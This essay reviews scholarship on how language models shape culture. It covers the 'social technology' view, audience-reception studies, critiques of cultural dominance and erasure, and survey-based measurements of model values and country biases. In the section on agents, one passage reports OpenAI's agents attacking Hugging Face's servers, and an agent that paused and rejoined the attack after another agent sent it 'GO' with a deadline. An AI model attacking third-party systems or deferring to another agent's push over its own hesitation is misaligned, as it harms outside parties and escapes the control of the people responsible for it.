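When Farrell and colleagues call language models tools, they mean to stress their importance. They separate the kind of technology from the size of its effects. Steam power was not a cultural technology but changed culture a great deal, while Wikipedia, which is one, may change it only a little. They mainly compare models with print, which helped spread the ideas of the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and with markets and bureaucracies, which they regard as both causes and effects of the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Farrell, 2025), Farrell distinguishes this position from two better-known ones. He rejects the forecast in the scenario *AI 2027* that superhuman machines may soon escape control. He has more sympathy for *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects slow adoption, but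 thinks it offers few specific ideas about how society will change.

Farrell and colleagues leave open whether the change will make cultures more alike or fragment them. They connect this question to an old dispute, in which the sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would impose a deadening uniformity, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would acquaint people with other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight. Models could produce the uniformity Weber feared because they are most accurate about whatever is most common in their training data. But developers could also use models to bring out the variety of views in human writing, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate one another.

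These arguments differ in strength, because the pull towards the common case follows from how models learn, whereas somebody would have to decide to build the debating models. Mill expected people to remain different and get to know one another better, so he did not predict fragmentation. Farrell and Shalizi point out that two officials who ask a model what a policy means may get radically different answers if they word their questions differently. This gives the thesis a more direct route to fragmentation, because if it happened across a society, people could use the same model and end up with fewer shared interpretations than before.

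### Models that carry out long tasks

Shalizi made the boldest version of the claim that models are not agents. He wrote in April 2025 that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, that they don't reason or plan, and that they lack goals even in the sense in which a thermostat has one. *¿Realmente ha resuelto OpenAI el problema de Navier‑Stokes?* (Tomé, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, which it had reached with about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel for 88 hours. The result establishes that the equations can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

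An agent in this sense is a language model connected to other programs. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the result goes into the model's prompt, and the model writes the next command. In mathematics the other program is often Lean, which checks proofs. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches on the heating if the room is too cold. An agent that submits a proof to Lean, reads the error message and tries another step works similarly, with a valid proof as the setting. If a thermostat counts as pursuing a goal, so does the whole agent, even if the model alone only predicts tokens, and Shalizi's claim is false of the agents now in use.

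Shalizi and Farrell (2026) respond to such cases in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They once compared models with card catalogues, but now describe an agent as a vast store of human writing that can narrate itself and act out the story in the world. They borrow the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is live and belongs to individuals, and intellect, the frozen knowledge that a community keeps in its books, and argue that agents put intellect to work. When OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of them seemed to realize what it was taking part in and paused. It rejoined after another agent sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Shalizi and Farrell think the message moved it onto a different narrative track.

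This may well explain the agent's behaviour, but an attack that has its source in stories is still an action. Mathematics also poses a problem for the distinction between intellect and intelligence. Shalizi and Farrell say that a brilliant mathematician can reach new ideas by assembling other people's insights from distant rooms of the house of intellect, and that agents join distant rooms too. If this counts as intelligence in the mathematician, they need a further reason to deny it to the agents. The mathematician Nestor Guillen, on whom they draw, doesn't rely on such a denial when he argues, in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), that mathematicians should greet a new idea from a model with communal pride because it grew out of what their community had built. One can accept this and still hold that the agents found something new, as mathematicians who learned from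 their predecessors regularly do.

The tasks that agents do badly give the thesis better support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people, and it published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own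 work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard the group sets for employees.

Models have improved fastest on tasks where software can check the answer, because developers can then train a model on its own successes and failures. This weakens one part of the thesis, since what a model learns from a proof checker is not a record of anything people wrote. Another part still holds, because software can't check a description of marriage or a war in this way, and models still depend on human text and human raters for such descriptions. That could change if models get much better at tasks that require judgement, and slower progress on those tasks so far does not prove that they won't.

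Other parts of the thesis do not depend on whether models are agents. An agent's report still loses information, as a human official's does. The relationship between a user and the people whose writing trained the model exists whether or not the model has goals. Markets and bureaucracies are made up of people, who are agents, so a social technology can contain agents. But the claim that people must be the source of everything new has failed for theorems. If it also fails for values and concepts, the thesis will remain a good account of how models reorganize culture but will no longer support the conclusion that people alone make the meaning.

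### Audiences that choose and reinterpret

Another argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on what models are, is that people select from what they see and hear and interpret it in their own terms, so even large amounts of one-sided material change them less than one might fear. The best-known evidence for this concerns *Dallas*, an American television series about a family of Texan oil millionaires. When broadcasters around the world bought the series in the 1980s, critics complained that it would export American values. *The Export of Meaning* (1990), by Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz, examined how viewers interpreted it. Small groups of friends watched an episode together and then discussed it. In Israel the groups were Arab citizens, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from the Soviet Union and members of kibbutzim. Other groups were in Los Angeles and in Japan, where the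 series had flopped.

The groups retold the same programme differently. Arab and Moroccan viewers tended to recount the plot in order and explain it through family roles and duties. Americans and kibbutz members talked more about the characters' personalities. The Soviet immigrants looked for the message and suspected the producers of pushing one. In one episode Sue Ellen, the wife of the villain J.R., takes her baby and moves in with her former lover and his father. An Arab group agreed that she had gone back to her own father's house, where they would have expected a wronged wife to go.

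The study is strong evidence that people can watch a foreign story without adopting its meaning, but weaker evidence that the story had no influence on them. Liebes and Katz recorded how people understood an episode on one evening, and viewers who changed Sue Ellen's destination could still have picked up ideas about wealth or divorce over several years of watching.

*Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 paper by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, made a similar case about generative AI. They argued that text generators increase the supply of falsehoods, but that supply was never what limited the spread of misinformation. Most people see little of it, and the minority who look for it could already find plenty. Farrell links their optimism to research by Mercier and Sperber on how well people spot weak arguments that others make. In later work, Simon and Altay pointed out that the disasters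 many people had predicted for democracies had not happened.

The argument so far concerns claims that a reader might recognize as false or hostile. Farrell also describes a reply by two other scholars, the "modal drift" hypothesis. A model's mistakes tend to sound likely, and there is no intention to deceive for a reader to detect. They may therefore seem more plausible than the truth, which is often odd. The same would apply to a stock description of a wedding or a childhood, which isn't false and gives readers no reason to be on guard.

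A chatbot also differs from television in that it adapts to its user. Viewers of *Dallas* in Israel interpreted episodes that were already finished, and they couldn't request different ones. A chatbot that has information about its user's background might, without being asked, write a version in which Sue Ellen goes to her father's house. This adaptation could protect local meanings, since people would get stories that already fit their expectations. It could equally make an outside view easier to accept by presenting it in familiar terms. The *Dallas* study couldn't test either effect, because the episodes were fixed.

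The other difference is that people present a chatbot's writing as their own, which viewers of *Dallas* didn't do with its script. A daughter who asks a model for a eulogy reads the draft as something she is about to say herself. Mercier and Sperber's research suggests that this matters, because people find flaws in their own arguments less easily than in other people's. She can still rewrite the draft, and many people would. If she doesn't, listeners will take its idea of a good father for hers, a first step towards what Liapis and Panagopoulos call recursive semantic normalization. Persuasion experiments would miss this because they measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions, and she may use the model's words without changing her mind.

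## The view that models spread the outlook of dominant cultures

Critics of cultural dominance argue that when a model helps a daughter write a eulogy for her father, the idea of a good father it draws on usually comes from wealthy, English-speaking societies. They say people elsewhere take the result for plain good writing because nothing marks where that idea came from. The argument rests on four factual premises and one moral premise.

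1. People in wealthy and English-speaking countries wrote far more than their share of the text from which models learn.
2. Models reproduce the assumptions in that text as neutral defaults, which users get unless they ask for something else.
3. The same few models serve much of the world.
4. People who keep receiving these defaults start to use them, and other ways of describing the world lose currency.
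5. This loss wrongs the people whose descriptions fade, because they had little say in it.

The argument gives no reason to object without its fifth premise, since languages have always borrowed new ideas and dropped old ones. The dominant culture need not be Western. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, mainly worry about Western defaults, but they mention that Qwen, a Chinese model, refuses politically sensitive questions. If much of the world came to rely on Chinese models, critics could make the same complaint about those models' defaults.

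### Language, perspective and reasoning

Sourati and colleagues argue that models narrow how people write, which views they express and how they reason. When people have a model polish their Reddit posts or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to guess the writer's politics, age or personality. In surveys, models' answers vary less than people's and are closest to those of people in Western, educated and rich societies. Asking a model to speak for another group can produce a caricature. When one model was asked what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration, it began by noting that it might not be able to see the US-Mexican border.

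Their example of different reasoning comes from research with children. Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals that share a habitat or depend on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. A chatbot tutor that always grouped beavers with mice, and never with the fish in their ponds, would teach only one of these ways of thinking.

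Schools and books also spread standard ideas, but a pupil has to absorb a method and apply it herself, and Sourati and colleagues think this makes it partly her own. A model can give her the finished reasoning. This would leave less room to reinterpret ideas as viewers of *Dallas* did, at least for users who copy an answer without working through it.

In an earlier version of the article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) blamed next-token prediction itself for smoothing over unusual views. That claim was too strong, because a model that predicts well gives a minority view its share of the probability, as in the example of D-Day and Stalingrad. The 2026 version puts more weight on the rest of the training process. Both versions give the least support for the fourth premise. They cite short experiments, including one in which Indian participants' essays became more like American ones, but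 list the effects of long-term use as an open question.

### Colonialism and erasure

Critics who call this pattern colonial mean that colonial institutions ranked European knowledge above local knowledge, that this ranking still affects who gets published and in which language, and that models learn it from the resulting text. They don't mean that AI companies govern territory or intend to suppress anyone. Some languages are used daily in homes and markets but hardly exist online, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) treats that gap as a direct source of injustice.

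*Insidious by Design* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks a model how African countries can develop. The answer is earnest, hedged and moderately critical of colonialism, but it contains almost nothing from African thinkers. On this account, the harm is that the student doesn't learn that African scholars have written development theory, and comes away seeing them only as people it is about.

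Any short answer leaves out most of what people have written, so critics need a way to distinguish erasure from ordinary omission. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list what a critic must specify. In the student's case, the target of erasure is African development theory, and the object to examine is the model's answer. The base knowledge, which the answer ought to reflect, is scholarship on development. The background condition, a pattern the answer should not reproduce, is the habit of leaving outsiders to explain Africa. The critic must then describe an alternative answer that reproduces this pattern less, and show that the actual answer emphasizes the target less than the alternative does.

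She could write an answer of the same length that discusses the Egyptian economist Samir Amin alongside Western economists. Her charge is strong if that answer serves the student at least as well, but much weaker if she can't say what she would cut to make room for him. A developer can't escape the charge just by pointing to gaps in the training data, because, as Liu and colleagues note, users may expect a general-purpose system to draw on knowledge in languages it never learned. People can still disagree about which historical patterns matter, but under the definition they have to state their disagreement.

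### Lacking a shared concept for one's own experience

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term hermeneutical injustice for the harm people suffer when unfair exclusion has left a gap in the shared concepts they need to understand or explain their own experience. *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) retells Fricker's main example, in which Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because her boss kept making unwanted sexual advances. The concept of sexual harassment was not yet in general use when she applied for unemployment insurance, so she gave "personal reasons" and her claim failed. The gap was unjust because women like Wood had too little part in the legal and political work that defined acceptable reasons for leaving a job.

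Falbo adds that an injustice can occur even when the right concept exists, if other concepts crowd it out. This fits language models better than an account based on missing concepts, since their training data includes many concepts that may seldom appear in their output.

An illness that Luo speakers in South Sudan call *nger yec* shows how this could happen. According to *Madness or sadness?*, their description of it includes every symptom in the psychiatric definition of depression except excessive guilt. But they define it by bodily symptoms, especially pressure on the stomach and diarrhoea. *Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* quotes a participant who explains that when a father dies, all three of his sons will cry, but the one who cries too much has *nger yec* and feels it in his stomach.

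Suppose this son describes his symptoms to a chatbot in English. It might suggest an infection if it focuses on his stomach, or depression if it focuses on his crying. Either suggestion could lead to useful treatment, but both split up what his neighbours would recognize as one condition. If nurses, official forms and eventually his relatives all used "depression" instead, he would still have a word for his experience, *nger yec*, which Wood did not, but people would no longer understand him when he used it.

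The evidence that models flatten such differences is indirect. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, had five models choose symptoms for depressed people from six countries. Clinical studies suggest that patients in Asian countries more often report bodily symptoms, but with English prompts the models reproduced this pattern in only 3 of 30 set-ups. They ranked the symptoms similarly for every country. The models were mostly small, and all are now old. The test also used a symptom list based on an American diagnostic manual, so it could not have detected an illness that people define differently.

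Kinship terms allow a more direct test. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*, while English uses "uncle" for both. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean, and stated the exact relationship in the prompt. The models used an accepted term between 24 and 72 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from four options in 91 percent of cases but wrote it in only 36 percent. The scoring may have missed some valid regional forms, and choosing a word is easier than producing it. Still, a model can evidently do well on a test of cultural knowledge and often fail to use that knowledge when writing.

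Concepts from other cultures can also enter dominant vocabularies. The Shona word *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", refers to both a form of distress and an explanation for it. *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that the American diagnostic manual now includes the term.

### When convergence is a loss

Sourati and colleagues accept that too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate, and that a standard language can protect speakers of dialects that others look down on. But standardization can unintentionally remove information. Repetition and missing words such as "the" can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and a model that tidies up a patient's emails would hide these signs.

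Variety can also make a group's judgement better than its members' judgements. Suppose a river will rise to 5 metres, and two engineers predict 3 and 7. Each is wrong by 2, but their average is exactly right. After consulting the same model, both predict 6. Each is now wrong by only 1, but so is their average. The general rule, which appears in Scott Page's book *The Difference*, is

(error of the average)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the predictions

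Before the engineers used the model, their average squared error and variance were both 4, so the group's squared error was 0. Afterwards, the average squared error was 1 and the variance was 0, so the group's squared error rose to 1. Convergence improves the group's judgement only if it lowers the average squared error by more than it lowers the variance.

This argument applies to questions with a right answer, such as the height of a flood. It is not a reason to preserve *tau* or *nger yec*, whose value depends on what their users would lose without them. A common standard does little harm if people need it for a particular task and can keep their own terms for everything else. A clinic can record "depression" in order to prescribe medicine and still ask about *nger yec*. The harm is greater if the standard removes the only word for a distinction that people care about, or if only one group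 has to adapt.

### Who stands for a culture

The objection to a foreign default does not settle whose outlook should replace it. Sakai and colleagues used countries to represent cultures and acknowledged that this hides differences within them. They also cite a study in which 60 percent of Malaysian Chinese patients with depression presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13 percent of white Australians. A model that predicted such symptoms for every Malaysian Chinese patient with depression would still be wrong about four in ten.

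A national average can serve minorities worse than a foreign default does. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how much say parents should have in their children's marriages, and in one country 80 percent answer 8 and 20 percent answer 2. A model with a foreign default of 5 is 3 points away from everyone. If its developer moves it to the national average of 6.8, its mean distance from the population falls to 1.92, which would count as an improvement in a study of cultural alignment. But its distance from the minority rises from 3 points to 4.8.

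Direct evidence that such adjustments harm minorities is scarce, but the kinship test shows that models can favor some parts of a culture over others. Across the five models, accuracy in Hindi was 43 percentage points higher for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. An American bias would not obviously explain this, since English uses the same words for relatives on both sides. The gap was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B but only 3 for GLM-5.1, so writing in Hindi does not inevitably produce a large gap.

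### Universal rights and wider access

Defenders of universal rights reply that some defaults deserve to spread, whatever their origin. Falbo discusses the philosopher Katharine Jenkins's example of English law, which until 1991 denied wives full control over who had sexual access to their bodies. A model that followed that understanding of "wife" would have told a woman that forced sex with her husband was not rape. On this view, a model should tell any user that forced marriage is wrong, even where most people disagree.

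Critics can answer that colonial governments also presented their own customs as universal, so a value needs better support than its frequency in English text. That is true, but the case for rights rests on what happens to people who lack them. That case doesn't settle every cultural difference. No one's rights depend on whether all uncles are called by the same word, for example, so a developer could oppose forced marriage everywhere and leave kinship, ceremony and many ideas about illness to local usage. People would still disagree about cases in between, such as how much weight an adult should give to her parents' advice about whom to marry.

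Others think wider access benefits people marginalized by their own society. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) observes that where few people understand gender variance, transgender people can lose access to healthcare, jobs and housing. A chatbot might introduce a transgender teenager in such a place to a concept that nobody nearby would offer. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), which concerns LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, considers whether models could extend the role of social media, where people already find words to describe their lives. Multilingual models could also widen access to medical advice, although *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* warns that their biases could increase health inequalities.

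This reply is strong for concepts that some group has already put into writing. Today Wood could describe her boss's behaviour to a chatbot and learn the term "sexual harassment" in seconds. A model trained only on text from the 1960s would probably have offered her "flirting", because women had not yet developed the concept and published it. Access to models helps less with experiences that nobody has named. It can also benefit one person and harm another, because the same English-language defaults could help the teenager and make *nger yec* harder to use.

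### Where the three views divide on the facts

The argument that models spread the outlook of dominant cultures fails if their outputs don't favour some cultures over others, so cultural bias matters more to this view than to the others. Scholars who see models as tools expect outputs to lean somewhat towards whatever is common in the training data. Models could help make shared meaning whether or not their outputs favour particular cultures.

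A model's cultural lean may come from uneven training text, in which case the model is summarizing an unequal written record, much as Farrell and colleagues would expect. If the lean comes from raters and company guidelines instead, a few firms are choosing defaults for much of the world. That makes the charge of dominance more serious, but it may also make the lean easier to correct.

To show that models change their users, both the critics and those who see models as participants need evidence that people keep what they get from models. According to the argument from audiences, people will mostly select from it and reinterpret it.

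Changes in a whole population's language or ideas would support the participation view whichever direction they took. They would support the dominance view only if they brought the population closer to a dominant culture than films, schooling and trade would have done anyway.

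## Whether models' answers reflect some countries' values more than others'

Researchers have mostly tested whether models' answers favour some cultures over others by giving models the questionnaires that pollsters give to people. This is cheap, and survey teams have already collected answers from most of the world for comparison. But models don't answer questionnaires the way people do, and since 2025 several studies have tested how reliable the results are.

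### Placing a model on the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey and related surveys to build the cultural map, a two-dimensional chart of countries' values. A country's position depends on how its people answer ten questions. Interviewers ask how happy people are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, and whether they have signed a petition. They also ask how important God is in people's lives, how proud people are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. In the other two questions, people choose the most important goals for their country and the qualities that children should learn at home.

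Researchers convert each answer into its distance from the average answer, measured in standard deviations, so that a ten-point scale doesn't count for more than a four-point one. They then calculate two weighted sums of the ten results, PC1 and PC2, with weights that capture as much as possible of the differences among respondents. A final step stretches and shifts the sums to give the coordinates:

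*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher *x* means more emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation, and less on survival, meaning economic and physical security. A higher *y* means more secular and less traditional views of religion, family and authority. Each country's point is the average of its respondents' coordinates. The two coordinates account for only 39 percent of the variation in people's answers, so countries can be close together on the map and still disagree about issues such as abortion.

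In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions to OpenAI's models. The final version, from 2024, covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey, or used a variation such as "typical person" or "world citizen". The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, calculated each model's coordinates with the same weights as for people, and measured its distance from 107 countries and territories. For example, a model at (3, 1) and a country at (0, −3) differ by 3 and 4, so the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

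On the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression. Their positions varied more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average and GPT-4o was more secular. The prompt asked the models to answer as an average human being, who is far more likely to live in India or China than in Finland. A model that followed this literally and accurately would have been near the middle of the map.

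Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. This cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance from Jordan's to 0.36. Depending on the model, the answers moved closer to those of 71 to 81 percent of countries. But GPT-4o's answers moved further from those of some countries, including some it had matched well by default. The distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan, which GPT-4o had not matched well by default.

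The procedure can make a model look more extreme than any population. A country's score averages thousands of people who disagree, while a model set to its most probable answer gives the same reply every time. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, and it answered 10 under all 30 wordings of the prompt. A country could average 10 only if every respondent said 10. As in the example of D-Day and Stalingrad, the most common view in the training text becomes the only one in the answers. The direction of a model's lean is therefore more reliable than its exact distance from a country.

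### What happens when the wording changes

If GPT-4o's position near Finland is a property of the model, it should hold when the questionnaire changes slightly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested such changes on five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 opinion questions that pollsters had asked in 15 countries. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In others they asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

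This benchmark is hard to meet when a model gives a single answer to each question. The questions had four options, scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 on the common scale. If a country's average is 0.5, no single answer can come within 0.16 of it, and switching to the next option moves a model's score by 0.33. Still, Khan and colleagues averaged the shifts over all the questions, and a model with a steady view would be unlikely to change its answers just because the options were listed in reverse order.

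They also looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs, such as one in an individualist tone and one in a collectivist tone, and the models rated which they preferred. Asking a model to explain its rating greatly changed its preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook. Telling it to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager or an applicant changed its preference between individualism and collectivism. Its preference for or against letters that accepted hierarchy hardly changed.

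A model that answers like Swedes about religion may not answer like them about work. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then sorted them again using only some of the six. When they used few dimensions, the new groups matched the full ones hardly better than chance. This was true both of models playing people from those countries and of real survey data, so the problem also affects studies of people. We therefore can't infer a model's views on other subjects from a map based on ten questions.

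On the same 180 questions, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as a typical person from a given country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real national answers as those national answers were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt that included examples reduced the ratio to 1.94. On these questions, real French answers would usually predict Indonesian opinion better than a model told to answer as an Indonesian.

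This result is compatible with the improvement that Tao and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The map condenses ten answers into two numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model portrays Indonesians as too trusting but also too proud of their country, their point on the map may hardly move. Errors can't cancel out this way when 180 answers are compared one by one, and the gap between single answers and national averages adds to the distance. A country prompt can therefore put a nation in roughly the right place on the map and still get many of its opinions wrong.

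Khan and colleagues also showed that the answer options in a questionnaire can affect whether a model appears to favor some countries over others. Mazeika and colleagues had reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, when made to choose whom to save, valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences among 11 countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

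Forced choices are still informative, because a neutral option can hide a slight preference. An employer who has a model choose between two equally good applicants needs to know which it favors when it has to pick one. But anyone who writes that a model thinks some lives are worth less than others needs to know whether it expresses that view when it isn't forced to choose. Khan and colleagues write that their work should not be taken to show that survey evaluations are "fundamentally invalid".

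### Noise, and a lean that all the models share

Nguyen and Ahmad calculated how much of a model's apparent position is noise. In August 2026 they published results for twelve models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the others were small, and they included four from Chinese developers and one, AceGPT-7B, that its developers had trained for Arabic. For each model and question, they measured how much the answer varied when they repeated the same prompt ten times (σ_seed) and when they changed its tone and wording (σ_prompt). They compared this with σ_culture, the spread of the different models' average answers to the question:

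noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

For GPT-4o's choice of national goals, the two noise components were 0.42 and 1.14 and the spread between models was 0.67, so the total noise was about 2.3 times the spread. This ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question for which it could be calculated, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. The abortion question was the least reliable, and the question about children's qualities was the most reliable.

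Tone had a large effect on some models. The researchers compared neutral prompts with friendly ones, in which they said they would love to hear the model's view, and combative ones, in which they demanded a direct and decisive answer. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

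The label σ_culture is misleading, because the quantity measures only how much the models differ from one another and includes no data about any culture. Suppose three models answer 8, 9 and 10 on average when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. The standard deviation is 1. If σ_seed is 0.5 and σ_prompt is 0.7 for each model, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.7) / 1 = 1.2, and nobody can safely say that the third model is more liberal than the second. But if people in some country answer 2 on average, all three models are 6 to 8 points above them, and noise of about one point is too small to explain that difference. If the models all averaged exactly 9, σ_culture would be zero and the ratio infinite, even though the models would still be 7 points above the country's average.

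A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between models, but it is not evidence against a lean they all share. In this study, all ten models with a position on the map landed in its self-expression half under neutral prompts. The friendly and combative tones pushed them further that way on average, so the neutral tone did not produce the lean.

The other two models had no position on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B would not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B would not answer questions about national pride. Developers train models to be careful with sensitive topics, which are often the ones cultures differ on most. As that training becomes more common, the map may include fewer of the models that most people use.

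Nguyen and Ahmad think the shared lean reflects the survey, as researchers have given it to models, more than training data. They note that Chinese-developed models lean the same way as American ones, which is a fair objection to the simple view that each model reflects its home country. But human populations answering the same ten questions are spread across the whole map, so the questions alone cannot push every respondent to one side. The English-only prompts might contribute, although *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that no language has a fixed lean of its own on political topics.

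### Recent models, and countries that change

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoided the problem of single answers by asking four models to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, so the answers could show that a country was divided. The researchers averaged ten such estimates for every question. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were much newer than most of the models in the earlier studies.

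The study covered 40 countries and used a map with a smaller scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named a country, the models placed it on average between 0.15 units (Gemini) and 0.24 units (Qwen) from its latest surveyed position. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the average distance was between 0.49 and 0.62 units. Placing every country at the centre of the map would therefore have been more accurate, on average, than using the models' default answers.

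The models could say roughly what people in a country value when the country was named, so their poor answers without a name suggest a default set of values rather than missing knowledge. Naming the country reduced the error by 61 to 71 percent, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the three GPT-4 models that Tao and colleagues tested. The larger reduction probably came partly from better models and partly from the change of method. The survey's results are also public, so the models may have learned the published figures. Knowing those figures would count as knowledge about a country, but a model can know a country's average and still be unable to write as its people would.

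Even when the country was named, three of the four models placed populations too far towards self-expression. Qwen, a Chinese model, had the largest error in this direction, at 0.12 units, followed by GPT at 0.09 and Claude at 0.04. Gemini showed no such lean. The errors for individual countries don't divide simply between the West and the rest. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst.

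The surveys covered each of the 40 countries at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, so Daryani and colleagues could also check whether the models' answers reflected changes in values over time. When the prompt gave no year, the answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. This delay cannot explain the lean towards self-expression, because most of the countries had moved towards self-expression over the period, and outdated information would have made them look less inclined towards it.

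Ten countries, among them Germany, Brazil and Turkey, had moved steadily in one direction. When the researchers named the survey years, the typical movement in the models' answers for these countries was only 45 to 68 percent of the real movement. The models also overstated the movement in four countries that had barely changed, including Russia and Colombia. Six other countries had reversed course. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's answers turned sharply at the right time and covered at least half of the real distance. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model met both conditions. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned back at the right survey, in 2012, but covered just 19 percent of the distance.

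A model that accurately describes a country's present values could therefore still mislead users about how those values developed. For example, a pupil in Indonesia who asks how her grandparents' generation differed from her own may get an answer that understates the change. A textbook that repeats this answer would make the country's present values look more permanent than they are.

### How models rank and describe places

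Models can also favour some countries over others in what they say about them. In *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions, such as which of two countries is safer, has smarter people or has better bread. The model had to name one. For each topic, the researchers asked about every pair of 197 countries in both orders, a total of 38,612 queries. A country gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders, lost a point for each rival that beat it in both, and scored nothing for the rest.

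In Kerche and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's answers placed all high-income countries in the top group for smart people and most African countries in the bottom group, with Chad last. France ranked first for artistic people and for bread, but Iran ranked first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria did well in music. In its announcement of the study, the University of Oxford (2026) wrote that ChatGPT "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions", which fits many of the 311 topics but not all. It also wrote that AI amplifies the biases in its data. The study could not show this, because the researchers measured only the answers, not how the training data describe each country. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion of the causes interpretive.

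The rankings give an order but not the strength of a preference. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 0.1. At that setting, software raises the probability of each possible answer to the tenth power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model originally gave Germany a probability of 0.6 and Brazil 0.4, it would name Germany with a probability of

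0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98

The model gave the same answer to a repeated question 97 percent of the time, but even a mild preference would produce that much consistency.

Forced choices also don't show how a chatbot normally responds. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT which country is the best in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria. Few users would see a ranking of countries by intelligence. But the countries named in the long answer were all rich and mostly Western, so it showed some of the same bias as the forced choices.

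The countries that models favor vary with the task. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models associated Western industrialized countries with credibility and resilience. On a task about breaches of international law, the same models were harsher on powerful countries, whether Western or not. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between pairs of countries, and GPT, Gemini and Claude mostly chose the poorer ones. Gemini chose the United States in only 5 percent of the comparisons that included it, but chose Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly all of theirs. Wealthy countries outside the West, such as Qatar and Kuwait, were also chosen much less often than these three, which suggests that income mattered more than region.

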